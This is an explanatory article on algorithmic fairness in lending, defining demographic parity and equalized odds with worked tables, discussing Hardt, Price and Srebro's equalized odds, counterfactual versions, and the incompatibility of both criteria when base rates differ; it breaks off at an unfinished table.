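# Demographic parity, equalized odds, and the post-processing method of Hardt, Price and Srebro

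## Scores, thresholds and error rates in two groups

Algorithmic fairness is a field of statistics and machine learning that studies how automated decisions affect different groups of people. A bank that scores loan applicants may find that its model accepts one group far more often than another, or makes more mistakes about one group. Demographic parity is a condition on how often a model accepts people in each group, and equalized odds is a condition on how often it is wrong about them. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalized odds and a way to adjust a finished model's decisions to satisfy it. A small lending example is enough to define the rates that both conditions compare.

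A lender receives applications from people in two groups, a and b. The features, X, are what the lender knows about an applicant, such as income and payment history. The sensitive attribute, A, called the "protected attribute" in many texts, is the applicant's group, defined by race, sex or some other trait across which someone wants to compare decisions. The true outcome, Y, which the lender cannot yet know, is 1 if the applicant would repay the loan and 0 if the applicant would default. A model uses the features to compute a single number, the score R, and a higher score means that repayment is more likely. The lender uses the score to make its decision, the prediction Ŷ ("Y-hat"), which is 1 for acceptance and 0 for refusal.

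Using this notation means assuming that the decision does not alter the outcome and that someone has settled what Y records. The textbook chapter *Classification* notes that the first assumption often fails. For example, a prediction that a student will drop out may prompt help that keeps the student enrolled. As for the second, in the credit data that Hardt and colleagues used, "default" meant leaving a debt on at least one account unpaid for at least 90 days within the following 18 to 24 months.

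Here Y = 1 is always the favourable outcome, but credit research often reverses this. *Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (2026) treats actual default as the class to predict, and *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a worked example for the software library scikit-learn, makes "bad" credit the positive class. Even Hardt and colleagues give "default on loan" as an example of Y in their introduction and later give "not defaulting on a loan" as an example of Y = 1. The difference matters when comparing figures across papers, because a false positive under the reversed convention is a good customer whom the lender turned away.

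### Five rates from one table

Suppose that 1,000 people apply for a loan, 500 from each group, and that the score takes only four values. The counts are fictitious and include how many of the refused applicants would have repaid, which a real lender would not know.

| Score R | Group a, would repay | Group a, would default | Group b, would repay | Group b, would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 180 | 20 | 108 | 12 |
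| 0.6 | 84 | 56 | 36 | 24 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 70 | 36 | 84 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 54 | 20 | 180 |
| Total | 300 | 200 | 200 | 300 |

Of the 140 people in group a with a score of 0.6, 84 would repay, which is 60 percent. The other scores also match their repayment rates in both groups. Statisticians call such a score calibrated. In this example, the lender accepts everyone who scores above 0.5, regardless of group.

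| Rate | Meaning | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | share of the group with Y = 1 | 300/500 = 60% | 200/500 = 40% |
| Acceptance rate | share of the group with Ŷ = 1 | 340/500 = 68% | 180/500 = 36% |
| True positive rate (TPR) | share accepted among those with Y = 1 | 264/300 = 88% | 144/200 = 72% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | share accepted among those with Y = 0 | 76/200 = 38% | 36/300 = 12% |
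| Accuracy | share of decisions with Ŷ = Y | 388/500 = 77.6% | 408/500 = 81.6% |

The TPR is the share of people who would repay that get a loan. It is easy to confuse with the share of accepted people who repay, which is about 78 percent in group a and 80 percent in group b.

Accuracy is higher in group b, although the lender refuses 28 percent of the people there who would repay, against 12 percent in group a. There is no contradiction. If π is a group's base rate, then

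accuracy = π × TPR + (1 − π) × (1 − FPR),

so accuracy in group b mostly reflects how well the lender spots defaulters, who are the majority there. Accuracy can mislead more badly than this. *Classification* gives the case of a model that predicts, for every person, no fatal traffic accident in the coming year. It is nearly always right and says nothing about anyone's risk.

### What sets the threshold

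A threshold t turns a score R into a decision, with Ŷ = 1 if R > t and Ŷ = 0 otherwise. If t is too low, the lender makes many loans that go bad, and if it is too high, the lender turns away many people who would have repaid. The right t depends on how much each kind of mistake costs.

A loss function, ℓ(ŷ, y), puts a number on making decision ŷ when the truth is y, and the lender wants the smallest expected loss. Let correct decisions cost nothing, let C_FP be the cost of accepting a defaulter, and let C_FN be the cost of refusing someone who would repay. For an applicant who will repay with probability p, accepting costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average and refusing costs p × C_FN. Accepting is at least as cheap when

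p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The rule goes back to *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), and *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) gives it in this form. It doesn't include the base rate or the group because p already accounts for any effect they have.

If a bad loan and a missed good loan cost a lender the same, the threshold is one half. In *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt imagine a bank that makes $300 on a repaid loan and loses $700 on a default. Its threshold is 700/1,000, or a 70 percent chance of repayment. Hardt, Price and Srebro instead worked from a threshold to the costs. In their data, a FICO credit score of 620, a common bar for prime-rate loans in the United States, corresponded to an 82 percent chance of not defaulting on any account. They therefore studied a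 lender for whom a bad loan is 82/18, or about 4.6, times as costly as a missed good loan.

Elkan objects to measuring the costs in a table from different baselines. A table does this if it charges $300 for refusing a good applicant and nothing for refusing a bad one, because refusing either leaves the bank's cash unchanged. Totals from such a table can mislead, but the threshold is unaffected. Ling and Sheng show that adding the same amount to the cost of both decisions, for one true outcome, never changes which decision is cheaper.

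In practice, the rule needs real probabilities, which a model's scores may not be. The scikit-learn example uses records of 1,000 German loan applicants, 700 good and 300 bad, and makes approving a bad applicant five times as costly as refusing a good one. With those costs, the formula tells the lender to refuse anyone whose chance of default exceeds 1/6. A search over possible cut-offs instead produced 0.03, which reduced the total cost on held-out applicants to 143, from 209 at the default cut-off of 0.5. The gap between 0.03 and 1/6 is probably due to poorly calibrated scores, a sample too small to determine the cut-off precisely, or both.

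With a calibrated score, the rule gives the best decisions which that score allows. To get the best decisions that the data allow, the lender would need the Bayes-optimal score,

r*(x, a) = Pr{Y = 1 | X = x, A = a},

the true probability of repayment given everything observed about the person. This is also the score with the smallest mean squared error as a guess at Y, which is how Hardt and colleagues define it. Calibration is a much weaker property. A score of 0.6 for everyone in group a and 0.4 for everyone in group b would be calibrated too, and it could not tell any two members of a group apart. In practice the Bayes-optimal score is a benchmark that no one can compute, because with many features most combinations turn up once in the data or never.

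### The ROC curve

Lowering the threshold lets in more people who repay and more who default. For all 1,000 applicants together, with the $300 gain and the $700 loss, the possibilities are these:

| Lender accepts | FPR | TPR | Correct decisions | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 0% | 0% | 500 | $0 |
| score 0.9 only | 6.4% | 57.6% | 756 | $64,000 |
| 0.6 and above | 22.4% | 81.6% | 796 | $44,000 |
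| 0.3 and above | 53.2% | 94.8% | 708 | −$44,000 |
| everybody | 100% | 100% | 500 | −$200,000 |

The most accurate threshold differs from the most profitable one. People who score 0.6 are more likely than not to repay, so accepting them raises accuracy, but each such loan loses $100 on average.

The ROC curve of the score plots the five rows as points, with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical, and joins them. ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic", a name from signal processing. The curve always runs from the bottom left corner, where the lender accepts nobody, to the top right, where the lender accepts everybody.

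A perfect score places every repayer above every defaulter. Its curve rises straight up the left edge to the top left corner, where the TPR is 1 and the FPR is 0, and then follows the top edge. A random score has the same distribution among repayers as among defaulters, so any threshold admits equal shares of both and the curve is the diagonal. The curve of a useful score bends above the diagonal. Sameni (2025), in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves*, considers scores that form two overlapping bell curves, one for each outcome. The further apart or narrower the bells are, the closer the ROC curve comes to the top left corner.

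The area under the curve summarizes this in one number, the probability that a randomly chosen repayer outscores a randomly chosen defaulter. It is 0.5 for a random score and 1 for a perfect one. Sameni's formula gives 0.76 for two bell curves of equal width whose centres lie one standard deviation apart, and 0.92 when they lie two apart. The score in the example has an area of about 0.86, counting ties as half.

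The costs have a place on the plot as well. *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (2026) shows that at the best threshold the slope of a smooth curve equals

(C_FP / C_FN) × (1 − π) / π.

Half the applicants in the example would repay, so the $700 and $300 figures give a target slope of about 2.3. The joined-up curve has a slope of 9 on its first segment and 1.5 on its second. The target lies between these slopes, so the lender should stop at the corner where the segments meet and accept only applicants who score 0.9. This option also has the highest figure in the profit column.

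If the score distributions for repayers and for defaulters stay the same, changing the base rate changes this target slope but not the ROC curve. This makes the plot convenient for comparing groups with different base rates, though each group has its own ROC curve and the curves may differ.

### Why deleting the sensitive attribute is not enough

The lender with the 0.5 threshold did not use A when making decisions, but its error rates still differed between the groups. The lender could also remove A from the data before training the model, an approach called "fairness through unawareness". Hardt and colleagues reject this approach because of redundant encodings, which are ways of predicting the sensitive attribute from the other features.

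Sometimes a single feature can serve as a proxy for race. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a bank whose system learns from twenty years of loans that people in one postcode tend to default. The records don't include skin colour, but the postcode may correlate with racial origin. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, adds surnames and occupations as examples. Lenders rarely observe an applicant's race, so they commonly estimate it from surname and address to test their models for discrimination.

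Removing obvious proxies for group membership has limited effect, because many weak proxies can reveal it together. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) contrasts names on a résumé, which can reveal gender by themselves, with the visits in a browsing history, which reveal it only in combination. In an example from *Classification*, visiting pinterest.com is slightly more common among women, but a visit tells us almost nothing about a particular person's gender. Suppose a feature follows a bell curve in each of two equally large groups, with averages a tenth of a standard deviation apart. Guessing a person's group from that feature alone succeeds 52 percent of the time. With 100 such independent features, the best guess is right 69 percent of the time, and with 1,000 it is right 94 percent of the time. Real features are correlated, so accuracy rises more slowly, but large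 datasets have many of them.

A model trained on the remaining features can then reconstruct the deleted attribute without anyone intending it, because doing so improves its predictions. If X completely determines A, then Pr{Y = 1 | X, A} and Pr{Y = 1 | X} are equal for every applicant, so deleting A does not change the Bayes-optimal score.

Screening features one at a time for correlation with A can miss some of the information they carry about group membership. Sharma gives the example of a yes-or-no feature that is "no" for everyone outside a group and "yes" for some of its members. If only a few members have a "yes", the overall correlation is small, but the feature reveals their group membership with certainty.

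If a short, hand-picked list of features is used and the features are roughly independent of one another, there may be no good redundant encoding of A, in which case deleting A does remove information. Whether that is an improvement depends on the case. *Classification* gives the example of medicines whose proper use differs by race where race correlates with an underlying cause, so prescribing them without regard to race can harm the patient.

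## Demographic parity and equalized odds defined

Removing the protected attribute A from a model's inputs guarantees little about how the model treats each group, because the model can reconstruct A from the other inputs. Demographic parity and equalized odds are instead conditions on the model's decisions.

### Equal acceptance rates

A decision rule satisfies demographic parity if Ŷ is independent of A. Knowing an applicant's group then tells an observer nothing about whether the lender accepted that applicant. For yes-or-no decisions and two groups, this amounts to one equation:

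Pr{Ŷ = 1 | A = a} = Pr{Ŷ = 1 | A = b}.

Demographic parity does not depend on the true outcome Y. The lender in the example accepts 68 percent of group a and 36 percent of group b, so its decisions violate demographic parity.

A score R also satisfies demographic parity if it is independent of A. Both groups then have the same distribution of scores, so any single threshold gives them equal acceptance rates, though thresholds that differ by group may not.

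Few real decision rules would pass an exact test, so people usually allow some slack, ε. One version limits the difference between the rates:

Pr{Ŷ = 1 | A = a} ≥ Pr{Ŷ = 1 | A = b} − ε,

and the same with a and b swapped. Another limits their ratio:

Pr{Ŷ = 1 | A = a} / Pr{Ŷ = 1 | A = b} ≥ 1 − ε.

With ε = 0.2, the ratio version corresponds to the 80 percent rule, a rule of thumb from 1978 US employment guidelines. Under that rule, regulators generally treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The lender's ratio is 36/68, or 0.53, well below the 0.8 threshold. (Hardt and colleagues print the inequality the other way round, so their formula describes a violation.) The rule may lose its official standing. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, by October 2026 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission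 had sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on inadvertent discrimination in hiring, probably the ones that contain the rule.

The difference and ratio versions can lead to different conclusions. Acceptance rates of 2 percent and 1 percent are only one percentage point apart, but their ratio is one half. Rates of 90 and 75 percent are 15 points apart but pass the 80 percent rule. The ratio also depends on whether one compares acceptances or refusals. If a lender accepts 99 percent of one group and 98 percent of the other, the acceptance rates are nearly equal, but it refuses the second group twice as often.

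For scores with many values, *Classification* suggests capping the mutual information between A and R, which measures how much the score reveals about a person's group. Mutual information is zero exactly when A and R are independent. For the lender's yes-or-no decisions, it is about 0.075 bits, compared with 1 bit if the decisions fully revealed the group.

### Why equalize acceptance?

One argument is that all groups have an equal claim to the good in question, so each should get a proportional share. An objection is that people differ in ability and ambition. The next chapter of the same textbook, *Relative notions of fairness*, gives the usual answer that these differences matter between individuals but cancel out across large groups. If they do cancel out, a gap between groups points to unequal opportunities earlier in life.

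The chapter connects this loosely to the philosopher John Rawls, who held that people of similar ability and ambition should have similar prospects. But Rawls was concerned with how a society arranges its basic institutions, such as schools, with taxpayers generally bearing the cost, whereas demographic parity places the duty on one lender at one moment. Equal acceptance today also doesn't ensure equal wealth later, and the chapter cites theoretical work in which it doesn't lead to that result.

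Another argument for demographic parity is that the recorded outcomes may be wrong. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, give the example of immigrant communities that have historically borrowed from informal lenders. Records that cover only formal banks understate how reliably people in these communities repay. Someone who believes that such errors explain the whole difference in recorded repayment has a good reason to want equal acceptance rates. So does someone who thinks the records are accurate but the difference is unjust.

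Demographic parity is also easy to check because an auditor needs only the decisions and the groups, whereas error rates require outcomes that may be badly measured or missing. In some settings the decisions themselves also matter most morally. For example, almost everyone would rather go free before trial than sit in jail, whatever they would do after release. This is less true of lending because, as Mitchell and colleagues note, a loan that someone cannot repay can damage their credit record.

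### Careless selection and the perfect predictor

The best-known objections to demographic parity come from *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) and the 2016 paper that introduced equalized odds. One is that two groups can be accepted at equal rates and still be treated very unequally. Suppose the lender accepts 200 people from each group, choosing those with the highest scores in group a but drawing names at random in group b. The last column shows what it could have done in group b by using the score, with the last 20 places filled by a random draw among those scoring 0.3.

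| | Group a, by score | Group b, at random | Group b, by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Accepted people who repay | 180 | 80 | 150 |
| Accepted people who default | 20 | 120 | 50 |
| TPR | 60% | 40% | 75% |
| FPR | 10% | 40% | 17% |

The first two columns satisfy demographic parity exactly. But 60 percent of the lender's borrowers in group b default, compared with 10 percent in group a, so anyone who later reads the loan book will conclude that group b is a terrible risk. Dwork and colleagues say a fairness condition should prevent this practice, in which a firm does business with the "wrong" members of a group, perhaps to prove a point. They call such outcomes "blatantly unfair" to individuals.

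This can happen without anyone intending it. A company that has mostly hired from group a knows more about that group and has more data on it, so its model may select well among applicants from group a but almost at random among others. *Classification* compares the result to the "glass cliff". Struggling firms are more likely than others to appoint women and people of colour as chief executives, and are likely to replace them with white men if the firms then do badly.

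Demographic parity doesn't require carelessness. A lender that wants to be repaid has good reason to choose as in the last column, if it has the data. The example shows that parity is not enough by itself, not that parity is a mistake. Dwork and colleagues would add a condition on individuals. They assume a distance d between any two people, from 0 to 1, that measures how different the two are for the task at hand. Decisions can involve chance, but two people's probabilities of acceptance must differ by no more than d. Two applicants at a distance of 0.1 could have acceptance probabilities of 70 and 60 percent, but not 100 and 40 percent, which are the probabilities for two applicants who each score 0.9 in the example.

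Dwork and colleagues proved that this condition produces parity between two groups only if the groups are already similar, meaning that little movement would be needed to turn one group's distribution of people into the other's. For groups that are further apart, they describe a way to impose parity while treating similar people as similarly as possible, which they call "fair affirmative action". The condition requires someone to decide how alike two loan applicants are, and Hardt and colleagues point out that a suitable measure of this distance is hard to find in practice.

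The other objection is that demographic parity can rule out perfectly accurate decisions. Suppose a lender knows who would repay and accepts exactly those people. It accepts 60 percent of group a and 40 percent of group b, because those are the base rates, and so violates demographic parity. To comply at an acceptance rate of 50 percent, it would have to turn away 50 people in group a who would repay and lend to 50 in group b who would default. Any other common rate between 40 and 60 percent also means 100 wrong decisions, and a rate outside that range means more. Hardt and colleagues argue that a prediction equal to the actual outcome can hardly count as discriminatory, so a fairness condition should not forbid it.

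This is persuasive if Y is the right standard. Someone who defends parity because the records are wrong, or because the difference in repayment is itself unjust, will not accept that premise, since a perfect predictor of the recorded outcome would reproduce those errors or that injustice. In lending, though, part of the difference may be real, and then the 50 additional defaulters in group b receive loans that may harm them. The objection has less force for a good that helps people whatever their outcome.

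### Equal error rates

Equalized odds puts Y back into the comparison. A decision rule satisfies it if Ŷ is independent of A given Y. For a binary outcome and two groups, this means two equations:

Pr{Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a} = Pr{Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b}

Pr{Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a} = Pr{Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b}.

The first equation requires the true positive rate to be the same in both groups, and the second requires the same of the false positive rate. One group may still be accepted more often, but only because more of its members would repay. The lender with the 0.5 threshold violates both equations, since its true positive rate is 88 percent in group a and 72 percent in group b, and its false positive rate is 38 percent in group a and 12 percent in group b.

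One can also relax equalized odds. In *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2021) set one tolerance for the gap in false positive rates and another for the gap in false negative rates. The false negative rate, the share of people with Y = 1 whom the rule misclassifies, is 1 minus the TPR, so equalizing one equalizes the other.

Equal opportunity keeps only the first equation. People who would repay must have the same chance of a loan in every group, but the chance may differ between groups for people who would default. Hardt and colleagues introduced it for cases where Y = 1 is the advantaged outcome, such as repaying a loan. The weaker condition gives the lender more freedom, so it usually costs the lender less. It also fits a common moral view, which *Relative notions of fairness* sets out, that wrongly denying people something is worse than wrongly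 giving it to them. If Y = 1 meant default instead, an equal TPR would protect people who would default, and the condition to impose would be an equal FPR.

A perfect predictor (Ŷ = Y) always satisfies equalized odds, because its TPR is 1 and its FPR is 0 in every group, whatever the base rates. Hardt and colleagues claim this as the main formal advantage over demographic parity. When base rates differ, no informative decision can satisfy both criteria exactly. Useless predictors can also satisfy equalized odds, so meeting the criterion does not show that the decisions are good. A lender who refuses everyone has a TPR and an FPR of 0 in both groups, and one who flips the same coin for every applicant also has equal rates across groups.

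For a score, equalized odds means that R is independent of A given Y. People who would repay must have the same distribution of scores in both groups, and so must people who would default. The example score fails:

| Score R | Repayers, group a | Repayers, group b | Defaulters, group a | Defaulters, group b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60% | 54% | 10% | 4% |
| 0.6 | 28% | 18% | 28% | 8% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 18% | 35% | 28% |
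| 0.1 | 2% | 10% | 27% | 60% |

For the score to pass, the two repayer columns would have to match each other, as would the two defaulter columns. Each threshold would then give both groups the same FPR and TPR, and so the same point on the ROC plot. Identical ROC curves are not enough. Adding a constant to a passing score for everyone in group a would leave both curves unchanged, but a common threshold would then put the two groups at different points. If a score passes, any decision rule that uses only the score, such as a common threshold, satisfies equalized odds.

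### Who bears the cost of mistakes?

No lender has the perfect predictor, so lending errors will harm some people. In the example, the lender refuses 28 percent of the people in group b who would repay, against 12 percent in group a. Mitchell and colleagues describe equal error rates as what the people being judged would demand, since people who would act the same way want the same treatment. The lender sees only scores when it decides, and may care more about whether equal scores mean equal risk.

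Suppose the lender in the example keeps its threshold for group a but also accepts people in group b who score 0.3. Group b's TPR rises to 90 percent and its FPR to 40 percent, both within two percentage points of group a's. Another 36 people who would repay now get loans, as do 84 who would default. Hardt and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden of uncertainty from the disadvantaged group to the decision maker, although the lender may pass some of its losses on to customers, and those who default may suffer too.

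They also argue that the shift gives the lender a reason to improve. Equalized odds allows only error rates that the lender can achieve in every group, so the group it predicts worst limits the rates it can use. The lender gains nothing from more precise predictions for a group it already understands well, but better data on the worst-predicted group let it make better decisions for every group. *Classification* makes the milder claim that merely measuring and publishing error rates by group can push decision makers in this direction.

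The incentive works only if better prediction is possible. *Relative notions of fairness* describes a hypothetical case in which most defaults follow sudden job losses, one group holds more precarious jobs, and nobody can foresee the layoffs when the loan is made. Collecting more data will not equalize the error rates in that case. A lender could also comply simply by making worse decisions about the group it predicts well, since the criterion requires only that the rates match.

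The precarious-jobs case leads to the main technical objection, that even the best possible predictor usually has unequal error rates when base rates differ. Because the lender's score is calibrated, a score of 0.6 means the same risk in both groups. But 140 people in group a have that score, compared with only 60 in group b. If the lender accepts all of them, it accepts 56 of the 200 defaulters in group a and 24 of the 300 in group b. Group a's higher FPR thus reflects how its members' scores are distributed, and would remain even if the score were Bayes-optimal.

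Equalizing the rates means treating applicants with the same risk differently. After the change above, an applicant from group b with a score of 0.3 gets a loan and an applicant from group a with the same score doesn't, although each has a 30 percent chance of repaying. Mitchell and colleagues call using one cut-off for everybody "single-threshold fairness". This policy gives the lender the best result in each group if the scores are accurate and the lender has counted its costs correctly.

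This objection shows that a gap in error rates doesn't prove a model was built carelessly or with prejudice, but it doesn't settle who should bear the harm from errors when prediction is hard. *Relative notions of fairness* calls error rate parity the hardest of the standard criteria to connect rigorously to any moral principle, but defends considering it. If a lender wrongly refuses more members of a group that already has fewer opportunities, its lending may help keep that group at a disadvantage. The chapter doesn't treat this as automatically justifying separate thresholds. Where the gaps are large and better data cannot close them, it suggests that prediction may be the wrong basis for the decision.

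The argument for equal error rates is easier to make in tasks like face recognition, where the right answer is usually available in principle. The people the system gets wrong are no less "qualified", so there is no equivalent of a difference in repayment that could justify unequal error rates.

### When the recorded outcome is wrong or unjust

Equalized odds treats Y as the measure of who deserves a favorable decision. Suppose that 60 percent of both groups would repay, but the records wrongly mark 100 of the 300 repayers in group b as defaulters. A model that reproduces the records exactly has a recorded TPR of 100 percent and a recorded FPR of 0 in both groups, but it refuses a third of the people in group b who would repay. Equalized odds misses this because a model with Ŷ = Y always passes. Demographic parity would flag it, because the model accepts 40 percent of group b and 60 percent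 of the other group.

Mitchell and colleagues distinguish errors like these from a problem that would remain even if the records were accurate. Arrests are a poor measure of crime if the police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others. But even a perfect measure of crime would reflect social conditions, including decisions about which acts count as crimes. In lending, a group may actually repay less often because past discrimination left it with less wealth.

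*Classification* replies that the complaint applies to all supervised learning, the training of models on recorded outcomes. If people cannot agree on an adequate Y, the right response may be to stop predicting it. This reply is fair but limited. In making it, *Classification* concedes that equalized odds offers no protection against a bad Y, and an institution that is going to use the model anyway may find demographic parity more useful. Choosing parity for this reason requires judging how much of the recorded difference to discount, which cannot be determined from the records.

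Both criteria are also limited because they are "oblivious", Hardt and colleagues' term for tests that use only the joint distribution of the outcome, the group and the prediction or score. They constructed two situations that no oblivious test can distinguish. In one, an applicant's financial activity is related to group membership only through repayment, and the most accurate score adds a bonus or penalty for the group itself, or for a proxy such as the language spoken at home. In the other, repayment depends only on wealth, which differs between the groups, and the most accurate score is wealth. Most people would judge the first score more harshly. But the joint distribution of outcome, group and score is identical in the two situations, so any oblivious test must give the same result for both scores, and both violate equalized odds. Distinguishing them requires knowing what the features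 mean and what causes what.

Both criteria are also calculated only from the people who apply. If a bank discouraged a random half of one group from applying, that group's acceptance and error rates would stay the same.

### When nobody observes the outcome

A real lender would know from its records only that 264 borrowers in group a repaid and 76 defaulted. It could not compute the TPR, because it would not know that 36 rejected applicants would also have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It also arises in pretrial decisions, since nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released.

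Mitchell and colleagues describe two common ways to handle people whose outcomes are unknown. One is to fit a model to the people with known outcomes and apply it to everyone else, which can go badly wrong if the others are very different. The other is to assume that people whom past decision makers always refused would all have defaulted. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly, and both can distort the error rates that equalized odds depends on.

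Mishler and colleagues reply by restating the criterion in terms of the outcome under a particular decision. They write Y⁰ for the outcome a person would have without an intervention, such as reoffending if released. A prediction S satisfies counterfactual equalized odds if S is independent of A given Y⁰, rather than given the recorded outcome Y. The true outcome in the lending example was already of this kind, because it was whether an applicant would repay if given a loan. The restated criterion makes clear what has to be estimated, although it does not supply the missing outcomes.

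They illustrate the difference with a school district that assigns tutors to students at risk of failing. In this example and in their tests, 1 is the bad outcome, the reverse of the convention used so far. Without a tutor, 40 percent of a minority group and 20 percent of the majority would fail. In the past, the district gave tutors to 60 percent of the minority students who needed one and 40 percent of the majority students who did. Now it adopts a predictor that satisfies ordinary equalized odds, flagging 80 percent of the students recorded as failing and 10 percent of those recorded as passing in both groups.

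Suppose half of the students who would fail without tutoring pass when they get it. Then 30 percent of the minority students who needed help are recorded as passing, compared with 20 percent in the majority. The predictor flags few of these students because they are recorded as passing. Among students who need a tutor, it flags 59 percent in the minority and 66 percent in the majority. If the district gave tutors only to flagged students, slightly fewer of the minority students in need would get one than before. The drop would be larger if tutoring worked better. A predictor that satisfied counterfactual equalized odds would flag the same share of students in need in both groups.

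To estimate such rates from data, Mishler and colleagues need three assumptions:

- **Consistency:** the recorded outcome is the one that belongs to the decision the person actually received, and decisions about other people do not affect it.
- **Positivity:** everyone had some chance of receiving no intervention.
- **Ignorability:** among people with the same group, features and prediction, who received the intervention is unrelated to Y⁰.

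A model can then learn the risk μ₀, the probability of the bad outcome, from people who received no intervention and apply it to everyone. In group a, the counterfactual false positive rate is

E[S(1 − μ₀) | A = a] / E[1 − μ₀ | A = a].

The method weights each person by the chance that they would have had the good outcome. It also estimates how likely each person was to receive the intervention and uses this to correct errors in μ₀. The remaining error depends on the product of the errors in the two estimates, so the result can still be accurate when both are fairly imprecise.

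Mishler and colleagues tried this on COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica had reported that Black defendants who were not rearrested were twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high risk. The data covered 5,278 people in Broward County, Florida, but did not include who was released before trial, so the researchers counted anyone who left jail within three days as released. They estimated that, among defendants who would not have reoffended if released, COMPAS labelled 43 percent of Black defendants and 24 percent of white defendants high risk. Among those who would have reoffended, they estimated that it labelled 30 percent of Black defendants and 53 percent of white defendants low risk.

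They then changed some labels at random, aiming for gaps of no more than five percentage points. The false positive rates became 39 and 42 percent and the false negative rates 36 and 41 percent. The procedure changed 9 percent of the labels and raised the overall error rate from 36 to 39 percent. These figures depend on ignorability, and the researchers could account only for sex, age, prior offences and the severity of the charge. A judge sees much more than that, and the researchers declined to draw strong conclusions about COMPAS itself.

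Positivity is the harder assumption for a lender to meet. In a second test, on calls to a child-welfare hotline, Mishler and colleagues removed about a fifth of the cases because an investigation was almost certain, so there was too little evidence of what would have happened without one. A bank with a strict cut-off has the same problem with everyone below it. If it has never lent to anyone with a score of 0.3, its records contain no information about how such people repay, and it would have to approve some of them to find out.

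## Why demographic parity and equalized odds cannot both hold when base rates differ

Suppose a lender has test data with every applicant's true outcome and wants its decisions to satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds. If two groups of applicants repay at different rates, the lender can satisfy both criteria only by giving people who would repay the same chance of a loan as people who would default.

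### The proof

A group's accepted applicants include some of its repayers and some of its defaulters. If π is the group's base rate, then

acceptance rate = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR.

Under equalized odds, the TPR and the FPR are the same in both groups, so the acceptance rates can differ only because π differs. Subtracting group b's rate from group a's gives

acceptance gap = (π_a − π_b) × (TPR − FPR).

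Demographic parity requires this gap to be zero. A product is zero only if one of its factors is, so either the base rates are equal or the TPR equals the FPR. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020) derive the formula in this form in *Fairness Metrics*.

If the base rates are 60 percent in group a and 40 percent in group b, and the lender has a TPR of 80 percent and an FPR of 20 percent in both groups, it accepts 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56 percent of group a and 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 44 percent of group b. The 12-point gap equals the 20-point difference in base rates multiplied by 0.6, the difference between the TPR and the FPR.

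Under equalized odds, better predictions widen the gap in acceptance rates between groups. If the base rates are 60 and 40 percent, a TPR of 90 percent and an FPR of 10 percent give acceptance rates of 58 and 42 percent, while a perfect predictor reproduces the full 20-point difference in base rates. Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, state a theorem under which any two of demographic parity, equalized odds and a calibration condition conflict unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Perfect prediction does reconcile equalized odds with calibration, but it violates demographic parity whenever base rates differ. Their statement also omits the useless rule that accepts everyone with the same probability, which satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds at any base rates.

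A rule with TPR = FPR can be deterministic. For example, it could accept everyone born in an even-numbered month, if birth month has nothing to do with repayment or group. In each group, the people it accepts would repay at the same rate as all applicants, which is 60 percent in group a and 40 percent in group b. A bank that gains $300 on a repaid loan and loses $700 on a default would lose an average of $200 per loan, so its best way to satisfy both criteria would be to lend to nobody.

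Demographic parity alone reduces accuracy much less. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019), a paper on training models to meet such criteria, shows that the error rate in at least one group must be at least half the difference in base rates, which is 10 percent here. Adding equalized odds raises the overall error rate for two equally large groups to 50 percent, whatever share of applicants the lender accepts.

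The result also holds for scores, which *Classification* proves by applying the same argument to each score value. If a score satisfies both criteria and base rates differ, every value must be equally common among repayers and defaulters, so the score carries no information about repayment. The conflict remains with more than two groups, since one pair with different base rates is enough to cause it.

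### Two lines on the ROC plot

Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, show the conflict on the ROC plot. Suppose the lender must accept the same share q of each group. The acceptance formula then ties each group's TPR to its FPR:

TPR = q/π − ((1 − π)/π) × FPR.

This is a straight line that slopes downwards, because a lender that accepts more defaulters must accept fewer repayers to keep its total at q. The slope depends on the base rate, and is −2/3 when the base rate is 60 percent and −3/2 when it is 40 percent.

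Both lines pass through the point (q, q), because a lender that accepts both repayers and defaulters at rate q accepts a fraction q of any group. Lines with different slopes cross only once, so this is the only point the groups can share. It lies on the diagonal, where decisions are no better than chance.

The picture also shows how demographic parity affects error rates when decisions are informative. Suppose both groups have the same ROC curve, which bends above the diagonal. The parity line is steeper for the group with the lower base rate, so it meets the curve further to the right and higher up. That group therefore has both a higher FPR and a higher TPR. In lending, this means larger shares of its defaulters and its repayers get loans than in the other group.

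Bargh and colleagues illustrate this with a fictitious bank that uses a model to preselect mortgage applications for closer review. Of 6,000 applicants with long work experience, 2,000 would repay on time, a base rate of 33 percent. Of 2,000 younger applicants, 200 would repay on time, a base rate of 10 percent. The table shows four ways the bank could operate, with the figure for experienced applicants first in each pair.

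| Point | FPR | TPR | Preselected | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
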